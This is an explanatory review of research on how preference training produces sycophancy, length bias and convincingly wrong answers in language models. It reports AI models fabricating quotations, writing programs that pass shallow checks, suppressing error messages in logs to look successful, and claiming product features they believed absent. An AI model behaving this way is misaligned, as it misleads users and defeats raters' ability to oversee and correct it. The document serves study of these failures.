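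The reward model for Claude 2 scored a persuasive falsehood above a bare correction, such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", 95% of the time. A bare correction is not much help, so its low score may partly reflect the missing explanation. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the falsehood, but for the hardest misconceptions the falsehood still scored higher 45% of the time. Five crowdworkers without internet access also compared each explained correction with a falsehood. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The false beliefs belonged to an imaginary user, so the crowdworkers are unlikely to have chosen falsehoods because they felt flattered. They probably could not tell which reply was right, a problem that better-informed raters or more votes might reduce.

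Training with these preferences had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the chosen replies repeated fewer of the users' mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, biased feedback and the repetition of wrong attributions both increased. The same reward model favoured sycophancy less when the researchers inserted a request for truthful answers into the conversation before it scored the replies. So it had learned something about truthfulness that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect.

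In another test, a model instructed to be sycophantic produced 4,096 replies to each misconception, and the reward model picked one. For the hardest misconceptions, the chosen reply was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A judge that always preferred a truthful reply would have reduced this to about 25%, so in many cases the reward model picked a sycophantic reply when a truthful one was available.

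### Where sycophancy enters training

An earlier result had already made it less clear that raters were to blame for models agreeing with users. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues had users introduce themselves, state their views and ask a question with two possible answers. According to *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size*, a post on the forum LessWrong, they found that larger models agreed with users much more often, that the amount of RLHF made little difference, and that agreement was high even in models with no RLHF.

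The post's author tried to repeat the result on OpenAI's models and found that the base models agreed with users at close to the 50% rate expected from guessing. The base model davinci-002 agreed about 53% of the time, and an OpenAI employee later reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4. Two models with further training, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic. Neither a different scoring rule nor a prompt closer to the original explained why Anthropic's base models behaved differently. One commenter suspected that Anthropic's starting model had already received some training as an assistant, although the paper's description suggested a true base model.

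Newer open models allow a more direct test, because their developers publish a copy from each stage of training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues ran three tests of sycophancy on three such models in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026). SycEval measures how often a model gives up a correct answer under pressure. The questions from Perez and colleagues measure how often a model sides with the user's opinion. ELEPHANT measures how often advice validates the user emotionally, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing of a problem.

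| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez and colleagues | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
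| Perez and colleagues | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. The average rise was 4.2 percentage points. On the opinion and advice tests, supervised fine-tuning made a much larger difference in most cases. Among the stages that follow supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3's last stage produced the biggest rise, taking its opinion score from 81.8% to 93.5%. That stage uses rewards that a machine can verify, so a developer can't assume that sycophancy comes from raters just because it appears late in training.

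These results weaken the claim that preference feedback is the main source of sycophancy, but they do not rule out that raters contribute to it. The three models are small, and their developers used DPO or a related method, so the tests do not cover reinforcement learning on the choices of Anthropic's crowdworkers or ChatGPT's users. Supervised fine-tuning may also pass on raters' preferences indirectly. OpenAI describes fine-tuning its models on ideal replies "written by humans or existing models", and an existing model may have learned to flatter from earlier preference feedback. The preference stage also left sycophancy almost unchanged, although it should have become much rarer if raters had strongly penalised it.

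Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, place the origin of one behaviour, dropping an answer when the user objects, later in training. Across 13 checkpoints from five model families, base models rarely did this, whereas every model with later training did. In tests by Yang and colleagues, however, base models gave up correct answers more often than any later version. The difference may come from how each team handled unstable answers. A base model can change its answer for reasons unrelated to the user, and Yao and colleagues separated the effect of the user's claim from how firmly the model had held its answer.

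### Length, lists and a confident tone

Models often write longer replies after RLHF. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the apparent improvement came from length alone. They used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model on WebGPT, a dataset of people's choices between long answers to general questions, and its average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared reward scores before and after training among answers of similar length, only 2% of the overall gain in reward remained. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, where upvotes took the place of paid comparisons, 53% remained.

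They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

where L is a target length. On WebGPT, simulated raters preferred the resulting model to the fine-tuned model it started from 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on the learned reward. The simulated raters were language models and may themselves favour long answers. But length cannot explain the whole result, because the length-only model's answers averaged just 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition and padding, so the model had to write more descriptive answers to gain length.

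In the original WebGPT data, people favoured longer answers only slightly. Yet when the researchers balanced the data so that length gave no advantage, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The model seems to have relied heavily on length because it was the easiest pattern to learn.

Longer answers can be more informative, so developers need a way to tell when a preference for length is a bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes holding correctness fixed. A maths answer can be equally right whether it is short or long, so a reward model has a length bias if extra words alone lead it to score a wrong answer above a right one. *BiasReducer* (2026) instead uses votes from Arena, a public site for comparing models. It selects pairs in which the voter chose the shorter reply, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as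 much formatting. A reward model that picks the longer reply in these pairs favours length more than the voters did.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which two methods for reducing length bias more than doubled reward models' errors on prompts where annotators preferred the longer reply. It also argues that penalising length can shift optimisation towards sycophancy or expressed confidence, because reward models use several such cues at once.

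*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) separated formatting and several other features from content. A language model rewrote answers to produce pairs that differed mainly in one feature, such as whether they used a list. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Models chose the version with the list 89.5% of the time, and reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, so people mostly preferred the lists too. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one reply was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time.

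For jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed with people on more than half the pairs. In the training data, replies with jargon had won only 54.4% of comparisons with replies that lacked it, so the reward models may have turned a slight preference for jargon into a much stronger one. People chose the sycophantic version only about half the time, whereas language models acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. Replacing people with such judges would therefore have increased the reward for flattery. However, the flattery in this experiment was sometimes crude, as in a reply that opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" People may resist this more readily than a well-argued reply that happens to agree with them.

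In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the replies, another marked errors and a third rated assertiveness. Assertiveness and quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68. This could arise without bias, since better replies may simply sound more assertive, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed some factual errors overall, and missed more of them in assertive replies.

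Crowdworkers made the opposite mistake with the unsure replies, reporting more factual errors in them than in ordinary replies, while the researchers found fewer. The unsure replies tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. Raters who judge this way would teach a model to sound certain, even if the developer instructs them to reward honesty about uncertainty. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose replies received similar quality ratings. They treat this as preliminary evidence, since the models differed in many ways besides RLHF.

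### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o brought users' approval into conflict with the company's written rules. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

OpenAI then put the combined model through its usual checks. Offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had not specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's release checks also included no test for sycophancy. The company launched the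 update despite the testers' unease because users had responded well.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

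The company's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so users had approved of behaviour the company did not want. The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it counted thumbs-up ratings and similar signs of approval, and the new reward had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to please users at the expense of good advice would probably do well on such a test.

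OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together, not the thumbs data alone, weakened the primary reward signal. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. Because several changes took effect at once, it is unclear how much of the problem came from users' ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The company began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

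### Whether people prefer advice that affirms them

Developers can't tell from a thumbs-up what the user liked about a reply. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) directly tested how people react to affirmation in personal advice. The journal version in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds another experiment. The Decoder describes a case from the study in which someone asked whether it was wrong to leave rubbish hanging from a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o answered that the person had done nothing wrong and called the intention to clean up "commendable".

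The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done. They selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed the action in 47% of statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

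Three experiments with 2,405 participants then compared affirming and disapproving replies. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the Reddit forum and read a reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Participants rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chats they also reported 8% more trust in the model's competence and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. The affirming chatbot made them about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

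The experiments show that people prefer affirmation to disapproval, a narrower finding than a preference for sycophancy over good advice. In the live chats, researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. Nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to prefer the affirming version because the other condemned them unfairly. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often read neutral replies as approval. The written disputes are clearer because the community had judged the person to be in the wrong, but participants only imagined that the dispute was theirs.

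### Which sycophancy rates can be compared

Cheng and colleagues ran their tests between March and August 2025. Their preprint lists GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash among the models, so the average rates are not estimates for models released in 2026. The stage-by-stage results from Yang and colleagues are more recent, but they concern models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and provide little evidence about the largest commercial systems.

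A model's sycophancy score also depends heavily on the test. The final version of SmolLM3 scores 43% on SycEval, 75% on ELEPHANT and 92% on the questions from Perez and colleagues. The 92% should be compared with 50%, because a model that ignored the user's opinion and chose at random between two answers would agree half the time. ELEPHANT counts emotional validation as sycophantic, although some validation may be appropriate when a person asks for help with a painful problem. Training a model to stand by correct answers could lower its SycEval score without changing how it gives personal advice.

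Tests that use the same kind of material can count different things. Yang and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both used 3,027 open-ended advice questions. ELEPHANT scores how a reply treats the user, whereas Cheng and colleagues counted only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the user's action, which left 885 of the 3,027 replies for a typical model. A model that usually avoids taking a position could therefore have a high endorsement rate while rarely endorsing anything overall.

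Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, give another reason not to combine the scores. They examined three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier could identify the mode from the text of the replies only 57.8% of the time, but the model's internal representations of the three modes were perfectly separable, so reducing one mode may leave the others in place.

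Comparisons are most reliable when the prompts, the scoring rule and the judge are the same. Under those conditions, the final version of OLMo 3 is more sycophantic than the final version of Tülu 3 on SycEval and ELEPHANT, and equally sycophantic on the opinion questions. To show that a company's newer model is less sycophantic than its predecessor, a researcher would need to run both on the same test, and preferably on several.

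### The case for trusting users

Users can often tell things about a reply that developers cannot, such as whether the code ran, whether the letter suits the job or whether a list was easier to follow. OpenAI calls its thumbs-up and thumbs-down data "often useful", because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A developer who dismisses a widespread preference as a bias may be imposing their own taste. Some users want encouragement before criticism, and OpenAI recognises that one default personality for ChatGPT cannot suit the 500 million people who use it each week. It proposes to give users more control over how ChatGPT behaves, within safety limits.

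Developers are also not neutral judges of what is good for users. Cheng and colleagues argue that companies have little incentive to reduce sycophancy if it brings people back, and OpenAI released the GPT-4o update partly because users liked it. The researchers' measures don't settle what is good for a person either. Being less willing to apologise is harmful if the person owes an apology, but may be good for someone who has been taking the blame for somebody else's behaviour.

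Still, approval is weak evidence when users misunderstand what they are getting. Participants in the experiments often described the affirming model as objective, fair or honest, though it had instructions to take their side. Cheng and colleagues suggest in the preprint that people might like such replies less if the sycophancy were visible, but did not test this. Advice about a quarrel also affects the other party, who never gets to rate the reply.

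The weight a rating deserves depends on how well the user can judge the reply and on who suffers if it is bad. A user who prefers a numbered list to a paragraph can judge the format immediately and will live with the result themselves. But if a user is told they were right to stop speaking to their sister, they may not learn for months whether the advice was good. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would help in the second case only if the user eventually discovers the mistake and connects it with the advice.

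## Wrong answers that raters accept

Raters may want correct answers, just as developers do, and still reward a wrong one because the reply contains no sign of the error. Preference feedback then trains the model to produce replies that look correct. Often the model does this by being correct, and InstructGPT did fabricate less after its training. But a model can also learn to argue more convincingly for a wrong answer.

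Suppose a user asks what notice period a 60-page lease requires, and the rater has no time to read the lease. With invented scores, four replies might compare like this:

| Reply | What the rater notices | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, plainly written | No error | 1.0 |
| Correct, with a polished explanation | No error, good explanation | 1.5 |
| Wrong, with a polished explanation | No error, good explanation | 1.5 |
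| Wrong, and contradicts itself | An obvious error | −0.5 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters prefer the polished wrong answer to the plain correct one 62% of the time. With β at 0.2, optimisation multiplies the odds of the polished wrong answer relative to the plain correct one by about 12. It also cuts the odds of the self-contradicting reply by a factor of about 1,800, so training works very well against errors that raters notice. It doesn't change the relative odds of the two polished replies. A model that usually finds the right clause will therefore keep giving the right answer, but one that mostly guesses will learn to guess persuasively.

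### Approval and correctness in two tasks

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on people, using two tasks with known answers. One task used reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY, about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The researchers kept the right answer and the most tempting wrong answer to each question. The model had to choose one and argue for it. The other task used programming problems from APPS. A program counted as correct if it passed all of a problem's unit tests (34 on average), which run the program on prepared inputs and check its output.

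The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programming, then optimised each with PPO, using rewards meant to approximate human judgement. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of answers and arguments from this task and the other on users' votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they imitated the way people check code. Evaluators in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' judgements, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. The correlation between true correctness and evaluators' judgements was only 0.49.

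Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after RLHF. For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. For the programming task, they hired 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering with Python experience. The researchers had already dismissed another ten people from each group during evaluator training, for reasons such as low accuracy, carelessness or cheating. Reading evaluators had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Programming evaluators had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators did not know which model had produced an output, and they earned more money for correct judgements. They stated their confidence that each output was correct, and confidence above 50% counted as approval.

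| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. The paper's abstract gives the increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, which the table shows are percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators approved wrong outputs about 60% more often in both cases.

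Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups. If it did not change at all in programming, the approval and error rates imply that the whole rise in approval came from wrong programs. If it also did not change for the task-specific reading model, evaluators approved more of that model's wrong answers and rejected more of its right ones.

### How the wrong answers became convincing

The reading model fabricated evidence even before RLHF, but the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and an argument could switch from defending one option to defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and the fabrications supported the chosen answer. In one case, the model argued that redirecting money to open-access journals would bring publishers more funds, and invented quotations full of economic statistics. The evaluator agreed, citing the statistics. The model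 also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even an evaluator who checked them. Evaluators approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence than they had before RLHF.

Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After RLHF, wrong programs could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests, although the model had never seen those tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full APPS tests. The original model's program passed 58.3%, but the evaluator had easily found its error. The programs written after RLHF also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators could not easily follow the logic and relied more on testing. Training had also reduced the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list, just as it had reduced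 the noticeable errors in the lease example.

### Skill, time and the choice of reward

Lack of skill or effort among evaluators would not explain these results. Wen and colleagues compared each person's judgements of the two models and found that most people made more errors after RLHF, including 71% or 76% of the reading evaluators, depending on the reward model, and 90% of the programmers. The evidence for programming is weaker because it comes from ten people (p = 0.049). Reading evaluators used their full three minutes for both models. Programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them.

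Time pressure is harder to dismiss, because few people can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes. The researchers did not test longer limits or more expert evaluators. Evaluators might have caught many of the fabricated quotations if they had been given half an hour. The results therefore apply best to raters who work quickly on material they cannot fully check.

The most serious objection comes from *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), which inspected the original code and found that the reading model received only a short opening part of each passage during training. GPT-4o judged the shortened passage insufficient to settle the question in 86–88% of cases. The reading model could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and the reward models, which were given none of the passage, could not have recognised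 it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter for about 98% of questions.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages for both models. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can take longer inputs, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they restored the shortened passages and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the gain therefore came from the full passages.

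Wen and colleagues replied that they left the information out on purpose, because real raters often cannot check a long text either. That fairly describes some rating work, but their paper presents the setup as a standard pipeline and does not mention the restriction. A developer would also normally let the model itself read the document it is asked about.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation in their rerun, so nobody knows whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. They also did not retrain the programming model, whose original training had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They suspect that its limit of 384 tokens per program encouraged dense code. Most of the descriptions were complete, however, so of the two results, the programming one is better evidence that optimising for a shallow check produces errors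 the check misses. But the reward came from a simulation of how people test code, so the experiment cannot show how often training on people's actual choices has the same effect.

A control experiment by Wen and colleagues also suggests that the reward caused the rise in false positives. When they rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and the false positive rate rose much less.

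### Raters who see only part of what the model did

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe the general problem mathematically. Let s be everything that happened while the model worked, and G(s) its true value to the rater. The rater sees only an observation O(s), such as a final report or a log file, and forms a belief B about what might have produced it. The apparent value of s is the average true value of those possibilities:

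G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

where the sum runs over every course of events s′ that the rater considers possible. If raters choose between observations according to the Bradley–Terry model, with apparent value as the score, then even unlimited comparisons teach the reward model G_obs instead of G. Optimisation then raises the average apparent value.

Apparent value equals true value, plus any overestimate, minus any underestimate:

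G_obs(s) = G(s) + E⁺(s) − E⁻(s)

If training finds a policy with the highest possible apparent value but less than the highest true value, that policy must differ in at least one of two ways from a policy with the highest true value but a lower apparent value. Raters may overestimate its work by more on average (a higher E⁺), which Lang and colleagues call "deceptive inflation". Raters may also underestimate its work by less on average (a lower E⁻), which the paper calls "overjustification" because the model gives up some true value to avoid looking worse than it is. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, and the result covers DPO as well as RLHF with a separate reward model.

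The paper's main example is an agent that installs software while a rater reads the log. If an installation fails, the log shows an error, unless the agent has added an instruction that discards error messages. With invented values, a skipped installation might be worth 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. If the log shows no error, a rater who thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent skipped the step would value the outcome at −0.6. Hiding the error therefore raises the apparent value from −5 to −0.6 but lowers the true value from −5 to −6. The agent would get a better rating by hiding the error unless the rater thought the chance of a hidden failure was more than 83%.

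More suspicious raters can cause overjustification instead. In a second example, a successful installation normally produces no message. If the rater assumes that a missing message means the agent skipped the step, the agent learns to print a long log that the rater would rather not read.

A developer who knows what raters see and believe can try to correct for it. Lang and colleagues built this knowledge into the reward model in four small simulations. Standard RLHF chose a suboptimal action in all four, and the corrected version chose the best action in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. The correction fails when raters' choices lack the necessary information. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so no number of comparisons can show how much raters object to the suppression. Real raters' beliefs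 also vary and are hard to specify, although small mistakes about them do little harm when the choices are informative enough.

### Confidence and indifference to truth

Training can also change how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 70%. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's calibration error on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterwards. Post-training included steps besides RLHF, so raters may not be responsible for the whole increase. The figures are based on the probabilities the model gave to answer letters, which may differ from how certain its written replies sound.

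*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B as shopping assistants that could see product details hidden from the customer. Llama 3.1 70B played the customers and supplied the preference feedback, judging each conversation before the customer found out whether the product they chose met their needs. During training, satisfaction ratings rose while the real value of the customers' purchases fell.

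Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, then examined what these models told customers. Their title takes up the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's use of "bullshit" for speech that is indifferent to truth. The researchers varied what the assistant knew about a feature the customer wanted, and measured how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the cheapest product had it:

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
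|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The feature was not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To find out whether the models had become confused or had stopped reporting what they knew, the researchers also put each statement to them as a multiple-choice question. They treated the probability p that a model gave to the statement being true as its belief, and compared it with the model's claim to the customer, y, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The Bullshit Index is

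BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between belief and claim. An index near 0 means that claims depend closely on beliefs, as they do for an honest speaker and also for a consistent liar, who always claims the opposite. An index near 1 means that claims have little to do with beliefs. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. *Machine Bullshit* concludes that the models had mostly stopped committing themselves to the truth, and had not simply lost track of it. However, a model that says yes to nearly everything tends to have a high index, so the index and the table partly measure the same change.

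These models were small and were trained on one narrow task, with feedback from a simulated customer who could not check the claims. The effect was much weaker across 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of assistant, where empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims and misleading use of true statements each increased by about 8–10%. People also often disagreed about which replies contained these problems, so there was no reliable human standard for checking the language model that scored the replies.

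### Helping raters find the error

Developers can help raters find hidden errors. For example, a language model can write a critique that points to possible mistakes, so that the rater checks a specific claim instead of the whole reply. In the lease example, a critique that cited the relevant clause would let the rater check the notice period in a minute. Other methods break a task into smaller parts, generate test cases, or have two models argue for opposite answers. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on such assistance has not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, and name a 2022 study of model-written critiques as an exception. Raters may also make new mistakes if they trust a critique that invents flaws or overlooks real ones.

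Specialist raters notice more errors, but their time is expensive and they can still miss some. The programming evaluators had relevant training, ten minutes and the means to run the code, yet they approved nearly half of the wrong programs after RLHF. There was no less skilled group for comparison, so this doesn't measure the benefit of expertise. Neither the original study nor the rerun varied task difficulty to test whether help for raters remains sufficient as tasks get harder. Raters can still judge harder tasks if the answers are easy to check, as when anyone can verify the result of a long calculation. Help is likely to become insufficient where each check requires as much knowledge as the original work.

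Developers could also look for signs of deception inside the model, for example with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. An earlier probe was almost perfect at detecting flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write such code when it saw a trigger. Wen and colleagues tried an improved version on the programs from the RLHF-trained model, and it did little better than guessing.

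*RLHS* proposes a different approach, hindsight simulation, which asks for the rating after the consequences are known. A customer makes a decision based on the assistant's advice, a language model simulates the outcome, and the rater then judges the conversation. For example, a customer who bought a television because the assistant promised 8K resolution learns, before rating the advice, that the television lacks it. Because the assistant's description of the product does not affect the simulated outcome, the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes, even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate.

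The researchers tested the resulting models on 200 people recruited online. Participants had to find a product with a required feature, question an assistant and decide whether to buy. They rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase had the feature. A purchase without the feature was worth −1, no purchase was worth 0, and a suitable purchase was worth up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable product.

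| Measure | Immediate feedback in training | Hindsight feedback in training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to reject the assistant that left people worse off than if they had bought nothing. Real people made these judgements, although both assistants had trained on simulated feedback. The study used prepared replies in ten shopping scenarios where the outcome settled the only question that mattered.

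Many uses of a model, such as advice about a family quarrel, have no such clear or early outcome. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages. A simulator also needs the correct information to reveal an error. In the shopping experiments it had access to the product's true features, but on a disputed medical question it might make the same mistake as the assistant, and the rater would then see a reassuring outcome for a wrong answer.

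## When optimisation lowers a behaviour and when it raises it

Preference training makes a behaviour rarer if replies that show it score lower than the model's other replies to the same prompt, and more common if they score higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives an exact formula for the size of the change. The formula needs only the base policy's replies and their scores, so a developer can estimate before training whether the behaviour will become rarer or more common.

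### The covariance formula

The derivation begins with the exact solution to the training objective, in a slightly different notation:

π_β(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z(x)

As before, x is a prompt, y is a reply, r is its score and π_base is the base policy. But β now stands for optimisation pressure, which is the reciprocal of the KL penalty coefficient it stood for earlier, so a β of 2 here corresponds to a coefficient of 0.5. The factor e^(βr) is the reply's weight, w, and Z(x) is the average weight of the base policy's replies.

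Let g be 1 if a reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not, so that the average of g is the behaviour's rate. With E for the average over the base policy's replies to one prompt, the rate is E[g] before training and E[g·w]/Z after it. Since Z is E[w], the change is

E[g·w]/Z − E[g] = (E[g·w] − E[g]·E[w]) / Z = Cov(g, w) / Z

Cov is the covariance, the average of a product minus the product of the averages. It is positive if replies with the behaviour have above-average weight and negative if they have below-average weight. Z is always positive, so the change has the same sign as the covariance.

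This derivation also applies to behaviours other than sycophancy. The variable g could mark refusals, invented quotations or mentions of goblins, or it could be a quality score between 0 and 1. Shapira and colleagues set it to 1 when a reply endorses a false belief that the user has signalled, and exclude mistakes that the model would make without any hint from the user.

For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the formula becomes

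change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the base rate, m₁ is the average weight of replies with the behaviour and m₀ is the average weight of the rest. The product p(1 − p) is close to zero if the base policy almost always or almost never shows the behaviour. A base policy that sticks to a fact whatever the user believes therefore gives moderate optimisation very little sycophancy to amplify.

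### A worked example

Suppose the base policy flatters the author of a cover letter in 20% of its replies, and β is 2. If every flattering reply scores one point below every candid one, flattery has a weight of e^(−2), or about 0.135, for each unit of weight on candour. Z is then 0.2 × 0.135 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.827, and

change = 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.135 − 1) / 0.827 ≈ −0.167

The rate of flattery falls from 20% to 3.3%. If flattering replies instead score 0.25 points above candid ones, their relative weight is e^(0.5), or about 1.65, and the rate rises from 20% to 29%.

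The table extends the example to other levels of pressure. Its last column covers a case where most flattering replies score badly but a few score extremely well.

| Pressure β | Flattery scores 1 point lower | Flattery scores 0.25 points higher | 99% of flattery scores 1 point lower, 1% scores 4 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 22% | 14% |
| 1 | 8.4% | 24% | 18.5% |
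| 2 | 3.3% | 29% | 88% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 40% | over 99.9% |

In the first case, a β of 10 would still leave about one flattering reply in 88,000, because no finite β brings the rate to zero.

If the base policy never shows a behaviour on the training prompts, g is 0 for every reply, so the covariance is also 0. The scores then contain no information about the behaviour on those prompts, however much raters would have disliked it. The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real network uses the same parameters for all of them. What a model learns from cover letters may therefore affect its business plans, just as OpenAI's goblins carried over to conversations without the Nerdy instruction. The formula cannot predict how large this effect will be.

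When pressure is weak, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change is approximately

β · p(1 − p) · (reward gap)

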